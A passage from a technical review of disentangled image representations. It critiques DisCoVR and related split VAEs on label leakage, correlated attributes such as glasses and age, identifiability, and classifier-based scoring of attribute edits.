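If w and z have different sizes, a small network converts the class averages of z to the size of w. Slavutsky and colleagues argue that basing the prior for w on these averages encourages an informative z and discourages leakage, but neither effect follows from the formula. The prior depends on z only through its class averages, which can be computed even if z is constant. The KL term for w also contains half the squared distance between μ_k and the average w of class k. If w separates people with and without glasses, moving the two class averages of z apart can shrink this distance, and that separation in z is leakage.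 This happens only if the training code passes gradients through μ_k.

The prior seems to matter in practice. When Slavutsky and colleagues replaced it with a standard Gaussian, w became a redundant copy of z. This is surprising because, when z is clean, the two class averages coincide and the prior differs from a standard Gaussian only by a shift. The benefit probably comes early in training, when z still holds the label and the separate centres pull the two classes' w codes apart.

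In the objective, the adversary predicts y from z, but in the implementation it is a logistic regression on the pixels of the z-only decoder's output image. One training step runs as follows.

1. The encoders compute the code distributions for a batch, and the model draws z and w.
2. One decoder draws an image from z, and the other draws one from w and z.
3. The logistic regression predicts the label from the z-only image.
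4. It updates its weights to lower its cross-entropy.
5. With the regression fixed, both encoders and both decoders update their weights to raise the objective.

The last step of the published algorithm has a minus sign, which would lower the objective instead of raising it. An implementation needs a plus sign there.

An image decoded from z cannot contain more label information than z, but it can contain less. Slavutsky and colleagues accept this because the image gives the encoder a less noisy training signal. A classifier on z itself gave similar results but needed much more tuning. In their argument, they do not consider that step 5 also trains the z-only decoder against the adversary. Suppose one coordinate of z is positive for everyone with glasses. The z-only decoder can learn to ignore that coordinate, so that its images no longer show who has glasses. The adversary then cannot detect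 the label, although it is still in z and the other decoder can use it. On the swiss roll, the estimates of label information in z itself rule this out. For CelebA, they report no such measurement, so checking would require training a new probe on z.

They also prove that the game has a unique equilibrium, but the proof assumes that the set of possible code distributions is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The set of Gaussians is not convex, since a mixture of two Gaussians is generally not a Gaussian, so the proof does not cover the networks they train.

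### Correct inference can leak the label

One of the test cases can be worked out entirely by hand. Let z and w be independent standard Gaussian variables, let the "image" be their sum, x = z + w, and let the label y be 1 if w is positive and 0 otherwise. Since y depends only on w, z is independent of the label.

An encoder given only x cannot separate the contributions of z and w. Because the two play identical roles in the sum, the correct posterior for z is a Gaussian with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. This mean includes half of w, so its average depends on the label. Among images with y = 1, w averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and z averages 0, so x averages 0.80 and the posterior mean averages 0.40. Among images with y = 0, the posterior mean averages −0.40.

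A probe that predicts the label from the sign of the posterior mean, x/2, is right 75 per cent of the time. If the code is a random draw from the posterior instead, the noise lowers this to 67 per cent. The mutual information with the label is 0.19 nats for the mean and about 0.087 nats for the draw. The encoder computes the model's posterior exactly, so this leakage is not caused by poor training.

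An encoder that also receives the label can correct for w. Writing φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, the posterior means are

```
y = 1:   x/2  −  (1/√2) · φ(x/√2) / Φ(x/√2)
y = 0:   x/2  +  (1/√2) · φ(x/√2) / ( 1 − Φ(x/√2) )
```

For x = 1, the encoder without the label gives z a posterior mean of 0.50. With the label, the mean is 0.21 if y = 1, because a positive w explains most of x, and 1.42 if y = 0, because z must offset a negative w. Averaged over all images with the same label, these means are zero for both labels. More generally, averaging the correct posterior p(z|x,y) over all images with label y gives p(z|y), which equals p(z) because z and y are independent. Random draws of z from this encoder therefore have the same distribution for both labels and carry no information about the label. The posterior means are only guaranteed to have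 the same average for both labels, so their distributions may still differ in shape.

Hiding the label from the encoder does not prevent label information from leaking into z, and in this example it makes leakage unavoidable if inference is correct. This complicates Slavutsky and colleagues' criticism of conditional VAEs, that z can encode label information because the encoder receives y. An imperfect encoder that receives the label may still copy it into z, and it also needs the label to edit a new photograph.

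An encoder that sees only x can still produce a code independent of y by departing from the correct posterior. One such code is the absolute value of x, because the distributions of x for the two labels are mirror images around zero. This code is not constant and passes every leakage test, but it does not show whether z is positive or negative.

DisCoVR's objective pulls q(z|x) towards the leaky posterior p(z|x), while the adversary pushes it away. The trained model's z kept some information about the label, an estimated 0.037 nats, but less than the 0.085 nats for the exact posterior under the same estimator. DisCoVR was also the closest to the exact posterior, with a KL divergence of 0.17, followed by the CCVAE at 1.77 and the CSVAE at 2.85. Slavutsky and colleagues rank the methods by closeness to the exact posterior even for I(y;z), so a hierarchical version of the CSVAE that removed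 all label information from z ranks last in its group on that measure.

### The criticisms of earlier models

Slavutsky and colleagues' objection that the CSVAE allows z to carry no information applies to the version they print, whose decoder takes w and y but not z, and not to the original by Klys and colleagues. Slavutsky and colleagues probably did not train the printed version, because their list of loss weights gives the CSVAE a reconstruction term with both z and w, and one of their experiments makes sense only with such a term.

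That experiment used gene activity in 13,999 blood cells from lupus patients. The label was whether a cell had been treated with interferon beta, a signalling protein. Slavutsky and colleagues grouped the codes z into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the cell types, on a scale from 0 to 1. The CSVAE without an adversary scored 0.70, so its decoder must have used z. Otherwise only the KL term would have acted on z, and z would have held no information about cell type.

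In the same experiment, adding the adversary to the CSVAE reduced the match between z and the treatment from 0.19 to 0.002, but it also reduced the match with cell type from 0.70 to 0.41. The adversary had removed information that belongs in z. DisCoVR, with the same adversary weight of 100, scored 0.002 for treatment and 0.72 for cell type. This is the best evidence that DisCoVR's design keeps z informative, but no experiment removes only the second reconstruction to test whether it is the cause.

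The criticism that the CCVAE's prior encourages z to encode the label is also wrong for the original model. The confusion probably comes from a difference in notation, since Joy and colleagues use z for the whole code, including the part called w here.

Slavutsky and colleagues also object that DIVA treats z and w as independent, although the two become dependent once the image is known. In the example above, z and w must add up to x. But DisCoVR's model makes the same assumption, and its encoders draw z and w separately for each image too.

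### Results on the swiss roll, coloured digits and faces

The table shows the main comparisons, all averaged over ten runs. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Swiss roll: I(z;w) | Swiss roll: distance from the best possible accuracy, in points | Coloured digits: error of the z-only image | CelebA glasses: I(z;w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSVAE without adversary | 0.047 | 23.9 | 0.142 | 0.048 |
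| CSVAE | 0.031 | 18.0 | 0.181 | 0.079 |
| Hierarchical CSVAE | 0.002 | 30.0 | 0.141 | 0.055 |
| DIVA | 0.336 | 1.9 | 0.106 | 0.188 |
| CCVAE | 0.502 | 2.2 | 0.099 | 0.083 |
| DisCoVR | 0.005 | 1.1 | 0.087 | 0.030 |

On the swiss roll, a classifier cannot predict the labels from the points with more than 70 per cent accuracy, because 30 per cent of the labels were flipped at random. The hierarchical CSVAE's result differs from this figure by 30 points, which is consistent with a classifier that predicts every label correctly, including the flipped ones. The points carry no information about which labels were flipped, so the encoder of w must have copied the label it received. DisCoVR's encoder of w also receives the label, but its prior does not reward separating the two classes once z contains no label information.

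For the coloured digits, Slavutsky and colleagues made two copies of each MNIST image. They removed the red channel from one copy and the green channel from the other, and used the missing colour as the label. Both copies keep the shape in the blue channel. An ideal z holds the shape but not the colour, so an image decoded from z should have the average of the two colours. With correct labels, DisCoVR and the CSVAE without an adversary both had an error of 0.064, and DIVA and the CCVAE had 0.065. DisCoVR did better only when some labels were wrong. The table gives the errors with 30 per cent of labels flipped, where only DisCoVR drew digits in the mixed colour. The measure favours DisCoVR because it is the only one of these models that trains a decoder on z alone.

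On the CelebA glasses images, the CSVAE has a higher I(z;w) with its adversary (0.079) than without it (0.048). This does not necessarily mean that the adversary makes the separation worse, because I(z;w) counts everything the codes share, such as pose or skin colour, whereas the adversary acts only on label information. The difference may also come from the reconstruction weight, which Slavutsky and colleagues set to 1,000 with the adversary and 1 without it. In a single run with hats as the attribute, I(z;w) was lower with the adversary (0.213) than without it (0.360).

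DisCoVR had the lowest I(z;w) for both glasses and hats. Its reconstructions of the glasses images were slightly worse than the CCVAE's, with a negative log-likelihood of 135.7 compared with 131.8, and an epoch of training took 110 seconds instead of 50.

When DisCoVR decodes a face from z alone, faint "pseudo-glasses" appear whether or not the person wears any. We would expect this if z contains no label information. A third of the images show glasses, so if a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 on a dark frame and 0.8 on bare skin, the average, 0.6, gives the lowest squared error. Frames also vary in shape, which blurs the average further. If z held the label, the decoder would normally produce clear glasses on some faces and none on others, unless it had learned to make the difference undetectable to the adversary.

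If w is large enough to describe the whole face, the decoder that takes both codes can ignore z even when z is informative. The z-only decoder would still keep information in z, but that information would have no effect on the edited image. The low I(z;w) makes this unlikely, since two codes that both described the face would share a lot of information. A direct test would be to decode one person's z with another person's w, but Slavutsky and colleagues do not report any such transfer.

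## Attributes that are correlated with other features

The requirement I(y;z) = 0 assumes that the labelled attribute is unrelated to everything else in the image. Suppose instead that half the people in a set of 100 portraits wear glasses, half are old, and the two attributes agree in 80 per cent of cases:

| | Old | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 40 | 10 |
| No glasses | 10 | 40 |

Age alone predicts glasses correctly 80 per cent of the time, so it carries 0.278 bits of information about the 1-bit glasses label. A z that records age exactly must carry at least that much information about glasses. If z carries no information about glasses, it can hold at most 0.4 bits of the 1 bit of information about age. The rest must go into w or be lost from the reconstruction.

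The decoder can draw the wrinkles equally well from either code, but the CSVAE's loss is lower when age is stored in w than in z. If z records age, the best adversary's entropy is 0.50 nats instead of the maximum 0.69, which adds 1.9 to the loss at a weight of 10. Recording 1 bit of age also adds at least 0.69 nats to the KL term of z, or 0.14 after weighting by 0.2, for a total of about 2.1. Storing age in w adds only about 0.5, because the KL term of w has a weight of 1 and its prior depends on the label, which already reveals part of the age.

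### Glasses that arrive with wrinkles

Suppose Ana is 70 and wears glasses, and Carl is 25 and doesn't. If w also holds age, decoding Carl's z with Ana's w gives Carl both her glasses and her wrinkles. Age can also be split between the two codes. For example, z might record only that Carl looks young for someone without glasses. With Ana's w, the decoder would then make him look young for someone with glasses, and he would look older than he does now because people who wear glasses are older on average.

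Suppose a model reproduces the data perfectly, with z independent of both w and the label, and is used to add glasses to 100 bare faces with w codes from random wearers. These combinations of z and w have the same distribution as those of real wearers, so 80 of the edited faces are old. Only 20 of the original faces were old, so the edits must have aged at least 60 of the 80 young faces. A judge classifier may not detect this, since it can learn from the same photographs to treat wrinkles as evidence of glasses.

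Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, documented the problem for VAEs trained without labels. They trained 4,260 models, mostly on rendered scenes in which they had correlated two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. They scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate in the code. With the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Without correlation, size and angle scored 0.08. Typically, one coordinate followed size and angle changing together, and another followed deviations from that trend.

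Träuble and colleagues also prove that if the prior treats the coordinates as independent but the true factors are correlated, a model can match the data distribution only by mixing the factors. For the data in the table above, a model with independent coordinates for glasses and age would generate 25 young people with glasses in every 100 portraits, whereas the data contain 10.

Two of their findings are more encouraging. A model trained on strongly correlated scenes could still reconstruct combinations it had never seen, so a decoder may be able to draw a rare combination if it receives the right code. Replacing the two mixed coordinates with predictions of size and angle, made by a linear regression fitted to only 100 labelled images, reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17.

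### Balancing and reweighting the data

If age labels are available, the simplest remedy is to remove the correlation from the training data. Keeping 10 portraits from each cell of the table makes age and glasses independent, but discards 60 of the 100. Reweighting keeps them all and multiplies each image's loss by

```
weight(y,a)  =  p(y) · p(a) / p(y,a)
```

where a is the age label. The common combinations get a weight of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and the rare ones 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. Under these weights, a z that records age exactly contains no information about glasses, so demanding zero leakage no longer removes age. The weights should apply to every term, including the adversary's own loss. An adversary trained on unweighted images would still learn to predict glasses from age.

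Uneven weights make averages noisier. Here, an average over 100 weighted images is about as precise as one over 64 equally weighted images, which is still better than one over the 40 left by balancing. Neither method would help if the data contained no young wearers. Both also correct only for correlations with labelled attributes, and each additional binary attribute doubles the number of cells.

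### Independence given the other attributes

The other remedy is to leave the data alone and change the requirement:

```
I(y;z|a)  =  0
```

Under this condition, z can encode that someone is old, and therefore probably wears glasses, but within an age group it must carry no information about who wears them. A z that encodes only the age group meets the condition. If z also contains a copy of the label, it violates the condition by 0.722 bits, which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the age group is known.

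An adversary can enforce this if it receives the age label along with z. The encoder should then be trained to make the adversary predict 80 per cent for old people and 20 per cent for young people, instead of 50 per cent for everyone. A single prior p(z) still weakly penalises z for the 0.278 bits, but a prior p(z|a) that depends on age removes that penalty.

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, apply the idea to whole subspaces. With w for glasses and z for age, they require

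```
I(w;z|y)  =  0     and     I(w;z|a)  =  0
```

If two attributes are correlated and their subspaces are fully independent, at least one subspace provably loses information about its attribute.

Their training method uses a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two sets of codes apart:

1. Select the images in a batch that share one label value, for example all the wearers.
2. Keep their pairs (w,z) as real examples.
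3. Shuffle the z codes among these images to make artificial pairs, in which w and z are independent given the label.
4. Train the discriminator to distinguish real from artificial pairs, and the encoder to make them indistinguishable.
5. Repeat for every value of every attribute.

In the algorithm printed by Funke and colleagues, the discriminator's loss falls without limit as the discriminator becomes more certain, whether or not it is right, so an implementation should use ordinary cross-entropy instead. The method works only for discrete attributes, and it needs more computation as the number of attributes and values grows. Funke and colleagues used plain encoders rather than VAEs because the VAE objective itself encourages independent coordinates.

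The paper's simplest test has an exact solution. Two Gaussian quantities have a correlation of 0.8, and a linear model estimates each from noisy measurements of both. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results fit 0.1. The best unconstrained model explains 91.9 per cent of the variance while the correlation holds and 87.6 per cent once it disappears, because the model uses each measurement to correct the other. Forcing the two codes to be independent lowers these figures to 69.8 and 65.0 per cent. Requiring conditional independence instead gives 90.9 per cent in both cases.

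They also trained classifiers on CelebA images selected so that being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions on images with the same correlation:

| Training | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 |
| With independence | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 |
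| With conditional independence | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 |

Full independence reduced errors on the rare combinations but greatly increased them on the common ones. Conditional independence halved the errors on unsmiling men with a smaller increase on the common combinations, though a quarter of the predictions for unsmiling men were still wrong. The experiment had no decoder, so it supports the training target but doesn't show that attribute transfer improves.

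### Hidden correlations within one label value

Conditioning on a one-bit label can still remove too much. If older wearers mostly have reading glasses and younger ones mostly sunglasses, the style of the glasses predicts age among people with y = 1. I(w;z|y) = 0 then cannot hold while w encodes the style and z encodes the age, so either w loses the style or z loses the age. Conditioning on age instead avoids this conflict, but an "old" label can also remove too much. If 80-year-olds wear glasses more often than 60-year-olds, z must discard some of the difference between them to satisfy I(y;z|a) = 0.

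Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, call such variants of one label value modes, and prove that conditioning on the label loses information when modes are correlated with another attribute. Their remedy is to condition on the mode. Since nobody has labelled the modes, their method, CoDID, has to find them during training:

1. Train the encoder, a decoder and label classifiers in the ordinary way.
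2. Within each label value, group the w codes into clusters, using a method that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Shuffle z codes only within a cluster, and train a discriminator and the encoder as Funke and colleagues do.
4. Every few passes through the data, split or merge clusters using the improved codes, and continue.

Clustering mistakes can reinforce themselves. If a cluster mixes reading glasses and sunglasses, enforcing independence within it blurs the difference between them, which makes the next clustering more likely to mix them again. Splitting one mode into two clusters does less harm, because it only leaves some unwanted information in w, and a later merge can correct it.

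To protect mixed clusters, Hu and Chen weight the artificial pairs. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of reading glasses and sunglasses, and three quarters of the reading glasses belong to old people and three quarters of the sunglasses to young people. Old people with reading glasses and young people with sunglasses then each make up 37.5 per cent of the real pairs, and the other two combinations make up 12.5 per cent each. Shuffling changes all four shares to 25 per cent. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 restore the original shares, so the encoder no longer has to blur the styles to make the real and artificial pairs match. A small network learns the weights from how well the codes still predict the label and rebuild the image after a trial update of the encoder. Differences in the weights also help to decide which clusters to split.

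Hu and Chen tested this on coloured digits, with even or odd as the label, the digit as the hidden mode and colour as the other attribute. In training, 90 per cent of the 4s were red and 90 per cent of the 9s blue, so colour helped to tell apart two similar shapes with different labels. A second test used cut-out dogs on indoor or outdoor backgrounds, with working dog or pet as the label and 20 breeds as modes. The table gives the accuracy on the label, in per cent:

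| Method | Digits, same correlations as in training | Digits, reversed correlations | Dogs, reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 95.4 | 79.2 | 55.6 |
| Conditioning on labels, Funke and colleagues | 70.9 | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| CoDID, Hu and Chen | 95.4 | 85.2 | 68.3 |

Three of the five digits are even, so always answering "even" would score 60 per cent. Conditioning on the labels therefore did no better than guessing once the correlations were reversed. Hu and Chen built this hard case to expose the weakness, and the loss of accuracy will be smaller where modes and other attributes are less strongly related.

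Repeated clustering without CoDID's weights or improved splits scored 77.6 per cent on the reversed digits, less than ordinary training, so these additions matter. CoDID's clusters matched the true digits with 82 per cent accuracy but the dog breeds with only 26 per cent, so its advantage on the dogs doesn't come from recovering the breeds accurately. Although CoDID has a decoder, Hu and Chen judge it by label prediction, and nobody has shown that it makes attribute transfer cleaner.

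### When training can recover the intended split

Even without correlations, the data may not determine which split is right. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for learning without labels. Suppose two independent standard Gaussian coordinates describe pose and lighting. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, each a mixture of pose and lighting, with the same joint distribution. A decoder that first undoes the rotation generates the same images, so no method can choose between the two models from the images alone. The theorem covers any prior with independent coordinates and provides infinitely many such mixtures. Success therefore depends on whether the assumptions built into the model suit the data. In the paper's experiments with more than 12,000 models, the random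 seed and the loss weights seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

A label removes part of this freedom. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) distinguishes two properties of w. In the case of glasses, w is consistent if changing z never adds or removes them, and restricted if changing w affects nothing else. The paper proves that matching the joint distribution of images and labels guarantees consistency but not restrictiveness. Guaranteeing restrictiveness also requires labels for all the remaining factors, or pairs of images that share those factors.

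The reference ambiguity that Szabó and colleagues observed in rendered chairs can still occur. Suppose one coordinate of z, with a standard Gaussian distribution, describes whether a face looks left or right. The encoder reverses its sign for everyone with glasses, and the decoder uses w, which encodes glasses, to undo the reversal. Transferring Ana's glasses to Carl then also makes him face the other way. The reversal leaves the distribution of z unchanged, so neither an adversary nor a second reconstruction from z alone rules it out.

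Stronger guarantees are possible when training uses pairs of images with identical "content" and different "style". In an attribute split, content corresponds to z, and style, including the presence of glasses, corresponds to w. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) proves that training on such pairs can recover the content up to an invertible transformation, so that the learned code holds the same information as the true content. Content and style may be correlated, and content may even cause style, as when age leads to reading glasses. Recovery is still possible because the pairs show which features stay fixed. For example, photographs of the same person with and without glasses show that age does not change with the glasses.

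Other results use data sorted only into separate collections, called domains, such as portraits with glasses and portraits without. According to *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025), the conditions of an influential 2022 result include independent latent coordinates within each domain and the same distribution of content across domains. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) notes that earlier results also require the correct numbers of content and style dimensions, which are not known in practice. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) drops the requirement of statistical independence but still needs two domains whose styles have sufficiently different distributions.

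A single glasses label on ordinary portraits fails several of these assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens with one glasses label |
|---|---|
| Pairs of images share all their content | Most people appear with different poses and lighting, and no label identifies matching pairs |
| The image determines every latent factor | Sunglasses hide the eyes, so the image does not determine their colour |
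| All latent factors are continuous | The presence of glasses is discrete, and a bare face has no frame style |
| Content has the same distribution in both domains | Wearers are older on average, so age counts as style and belongs in w |
| Latent coordinates are independent within a domain | Among wearers, the kind of glasses may depend on age |
| The numbers of dimensions are known | One bit does not reveal how many numbers the frames require |

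The fourth row restates the original problem. Without age labels or pairs, nothing in the data shows that wrinkles are not part of wearing glasses. The network offers some protection against the reversed head pose, since a smooth decoder learns one rule for everybody more easily than opposite rules for wearers and non-wearers. This tendency probably explains why many splits work better than the theory guarantees, but it helps less with age, because a decoder that adds wrinkles along with glasses also follows a simple rule.

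## Transferring an attribute and scoring the result with classifiers

Edits can still be poor when the residual code passes every leakage test, because the decoder may ignore w or add wrinkles along with the glasses. Researchers therefore also edit images and score the results with a classifier. The scores depend on the editing operation, the starting images, and the code used for the new attribute.

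### Four editing operations

Each operation encodes an image, changes part of the code and decodes the result. With D for the decoder, m₁ for the average code of images with glasses and m₀ for the average code of images without, the operations are

```
difference of means, plain VAE:    D( z − m₁ + m₀ )
changed label, conditional VAE:    D( z, y_new )
chosen point, CSVAE:               D( w_chosen, z )
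donor's code, any split model:     D( w_Ana, z_Ben )
```

The first line removes glasses, and swapping m₁ and m₀ adds them. In the second line, the encoder of the conditional VAE that Klys and colleagues trained also takes the original label, so the user has to know whether the person wears glasses before editing the photograph. Creswell and colleagues' encoder needs only the image. With either model, multiplying the new label by a factor above 1 can strengthen the attribute.

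Klys and colleagues define the CSVAE's edit so that it sets the blocks of all other attributes to zero. This suits the Toronto faces, where each image has exactly one expression. But in a model with blocks for both glasses and facial hair, adding glasses to a bearded man under this definition would also remove his beard. To keep the beard, one has to fill the facial hair block too, either with his own encoded value (which requires his label) or with a point chosen by hand. In one figure, they combine three styles of glasses with three styles of facial hair on the same face.

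The first three operations are attribute switches and the last is an attribute transfer. Klys and colleagues instead use "attribute transfer" for giving a face a chosen style of glasses, even without a donor, and "identity transfer" for carrying the style of a specific image over to another person. The closest published evidence to a transfer is a figure showing the same styles of glasses and facial hair decoded with the z codes of many people. The styles stay recognisable from face to face, so w must hold some style information, but the figure has no accompanying score.

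### What else a difference of means changes

People with glasses also differ from other people in other ways, and the difference of means includes those differences. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) reports this problem in an online service that added and removed smiles. Removing a smile also made the face more masculine, because women in CelebA smile more often than men.

The size of the effect can be calculated from CelebA's label counts. Men make up 35 per cent of the smiling people and 48 per cent of the others. If smiling and gender each shift the code by a fixed amount, the smile vector m₁ − m₀ contains −0.13 times the shift from women to men, so subtracting it adds 13 per cent of that shift. The problem is worse for open mouths, which 75 per cent of smiling people have but only 23 per cent of the others. On the same assumption, the smile vector contains about half of the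 shift from a closed to an open mouth.

White repeated images until all combinations of the two labels were equally common, then computed the means. One can balance the training data of a split model in the same way, but here the VAE needs no retraining. Balancing works only if the other attribute has a label. For example, CelebA labels some photographs as blurry, and these also tend to be dark, but it has no label for brightness. White therefore blurred a set of photographs artificially and took the difference between the average codes of the blurred and original versions. Each pair differed only in blur, so the resulting vector sharpened images without brightening them. The equivalent for glasses would be to draw frames onto photographs of bare faces.

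An attribute vector can also serve as a classifier, with the dot product of the vector and an image's code as the score. For a VAE trained without labels, this method classified smiles with 87 per cent accuracy. Since 48 per cent of the images show a smile, always answering "no smile" would be right 52 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent accuracy for glasses is less impressive, because only about 6 per cent of CelebA photographs show glasses and always answering "no glasses" would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

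### The judge classifier

A judge classifier learns the attribute from real images and then examines edited ones. A full test has four steps.

1. Train the classifier on real images and measure its accuracy on real images that it has not seen.
2. Encode and decode held-out images without any edit, and classify the reconstructions.
3. Edit the same images towards the opposite label, adding glasses to bare faces and removing them from wearers.
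4. Count how often the classifier finds the new label, separately for each direction.

The classifier's accuracy on real photographs sets a practical ceiling, since even perfect edits would not score much above it. Scoring unedited reconstructions shows how much of the attribute the autoencoder loses by itself. If blurry reconstruction erases thin glasses frames from 20 per cent of wearers, a model could score 20 per cent on removal without being able to edit the attribute.

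In *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets*, He, Lesné and colleagues (2025) applied most of this protocol to a split model built on a stronger image generator. Their classifier recognised glasses in real test images with 98.1 per cent accuracy. After they exchanged glasses codes between wearers and non-wearers, it assigned the intended label to 97.4 per cent of the edited images. This figure pools the two directions, and the two groups were equally large, so one direction could have scored 100 per cent and the other only 94.8.

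Pooling can hide much larger differences. One method in the comparison adds glasses by moving every image's code in the same direction, and removes them by moving it in the opposite direction. Its pooled accuracy was only 79.5 per cent, but its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.985. The AUC is the probability that a random image edited to have glasses gets a higher glasses score than a random image edited to have none. The classifier therefore ranked the edited images almost perfectly, but about a fifth of them were on the wrong side of its threshold. This pattern suggests that nearly all the failures came from one of the two edits, either adding or removing glasses, and that this edit may have succeeded only about 59 per cent of the time.

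He and colleagues took the glasses from a donor, so their edits are transfers, but a classifier that only detects glasses scores them as switches. Another of their tests depends on the style of the glasses. They exchanged the glasses codes of two images, encoded the results and exchanged the codes back. In the published pictures, their method restored the right kind of glasses (eyeglasses or sunglasses), whereas the single-direction method gave everyone the same kind.

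The experiments with classifier scores differ in what they can confirm:

| Experiment | Edit | What the score checks |
|---|---|---|
| Creswell and colleagues, smiles | Switch | Whether the face smiles |
| Klys and colleagues, classifier | Switch | Whether the face has the new label |
| Klys and colleagues, pixel error | Switch | How close the edit is to a real photograph of the same person |
| Joy and colleagues, swaps | Transfer of all labelled attributes together | Whether a classifier rates the labels as it does for the donor |
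| Li and colleagues, attribute pairs | Switch | Whether the face has the requested labels |
| He and colleagues, glasses | Transfer | Whether the face has glasses and how similar the person still looks |

### A label that the decoder ignores

Creswell and colleagues started only from photographs of smiling people. They decoded each person's z twice, once with y = 0 and once with y = 1, and ran an independent classifier on both images. Only the images with y = 0 are edits, since those with y = 1 keep the original label and so show how well reconstruction preserves a smile.

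If the decoder ignores the label, the two images of a person are identical and the classifier gives both the same verdict. If it sees a smile, the image counts as a success for y = 1 and a failure for y = 0, and if it sees no smile, the reverse. Each person then contributes exactly one success, so the two percentages add up to 100. More generally, with C₀ for the percentage of unsmiling faces at y = 0 and C₁ for the percentage of smiling faces at y = 1,

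```
effect of the label  =  C₀ − (100 − C₁)  =  C₀ + C₁ − 100
```

The bracketed term is the percentage of unsmiling faces at y = 1, so the effect is the rise in that percentage, in percentage points, when the label changes to 0. An effect of zero is much more likely to mean that the label was ignored than that it changed equally many faces in the right and wrong directions.

| Network | Model | Unsmiling at y = 0 | Smiling at y = 1 | Effect of the label |
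|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | Full model | 98% | 100% | 98 |
| Residual | Full model without the adversary | 28% | 91% | 19 |
| Residual | Earlier conditional model | 22% | 85% | 7 |
| Plain convolutional | Full model | 81.3% | 100% | 81 |
| Plain convolutional | Full model without the adversary | 18.8% | 81.3% | 0 |

Creswell and colleagues emphasise that the full model scores 98 per cent and the earlier conditional model 22 per cent. The earlier model lacks both the adversary and the label classifier in the encoder, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Removing only the adversary from the full model lowers the score to 28 per cent, which is nearly as large a drop and isolates the adversary's effect better. The full model and the earlier one had the same reconstruction error, 0.011, so the better control over smiles did not make the reconstructions worse.

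They also tried an additional loss that trains the decoder to produce images whose label the encoder can recognise. Without the adversary, this loss did not help the plain network at all, and every decoded face smiled, whatever the label. The loss compares each reconstruction with the image's own label, so the decoder can satisfy it by taking the smile from z and never has to respond to a label that disagrees with z.

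The percentages for the plain network are all multiples of one sixteenth (81.3 per cent is 13 out of 16, for example, and 18.8 per cent is 3 out of 16), so the test may have used only 16 images. If so, small differences mean little. Adding the extra loss to the full model raised the removal score from 81.3 to 93.8 per cent, which would be a difference of two images. The gap between 98 and 28 per cent in the residual network is much harder to attribute to chance.

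### Where the CSVAE's lead comes from

Klys and colleagues edited test images in both directions. They compared the CSVAE with a plain VAE, a conditional VAE, and a conditional VAE with an adversary on z in the style of Creswell and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of edited images in which the classifier found the new label:

| Model | Glasses added | Facial hair added | Glasses removed | Facial hair removed | Glasses overall | Facial hair overall |
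|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 5.04 | 38.46 | 65.01 | 61.17 | 25.03 | 49.81 |
| Conditional VAE | 100.00 | 100.00 | 88.13 | 77.86 | 96.04 | 88.93 |
| Conditional VAE with adversary | 100.00 | 99.97 | 85.49 | 76.10 | 95.16 | 88.03 |
| CSVAE | 99.38 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 95.50 | 99.59 | 97.75 |

The overall score for glasses is a weighted mean. The test set has twice as many people without glasses as with them, so two thirds of the edits add glasses and one third remove them:

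```
CSVAE:            ( 2 × 99.38  + 100.00 ) / 3  =  99.59
conditional VAE:  ( 2 × 100.00 +  88.13 ) / 3  =  96.04
```

The CSVAE leads by 3.55 points overall, entirely because it is better at removing the attribute. Removal contributes 3.96 points to the lead, and slightly worse results on addition subtract 0.41. If removal and addition were weighted equally, the lead would be 5.6 points. On the facial hair set, which is balanced, the CSVAE leads by 8.8 points, also entirely because of removal.

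Removing glasses is a harder test for a conditional VAE than adding them, because z contains style information. If the person wears glasses, z encodes the frames, and the decoder has to suppress that information when the label changes to 0. Adding glasses to a face without them is easier because z encodes no frames, so the decoder can draw any glasses when y = 1. The CSVAE's perfect removal score is consistent with the model storing the style of the frames in w, where an edit can replace it.

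The rule about scores that add up to 100 does not apply to this table, because the two directions start from different people. If a decoder ignored the label and reconstructed every image perfectly, non-wearers would stay without glasses, wearers would keep theirs, and both scores would be zero. The plain VAE scores close to zero for adding glasses but removes them in 65 per cent of cases. Some of these glasses may have disappeared in reconstruction, but we cannot tell how many because Klys and colleagues give no scores for unedited reconstructions. Adding glasses probably fails because m₁ averages over many frame styles, so the decoder draws only a faint mark around the eyes.

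On the Toronto faces, the classifier chooses among seven expressions. The CSVAE scored 76.2 per cent, the conditional VAE 63.0, its version with an adversary 62.3 and the plain VAE 19.1. These are unweighted means over the seven target expressions. The CSVAE led the conditional VAE by 20 points for anger but by less than 4 for sadness, where the CSVAE succeeded in only 47 per cent of attempts.

A perfect removal score also doesn't measure whether the rest of the face has changed. Li and colleagues examined the published CSVAE pictures and found that moving through the glasses subspace changed the area around the eyes and mouth and made one person look older. In another example, the smile became narrower and the lower face more masculine. One would expect these changes if glasses wearers in the training data are more often old and male and w encodes that difference.

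### One point in w for everybody

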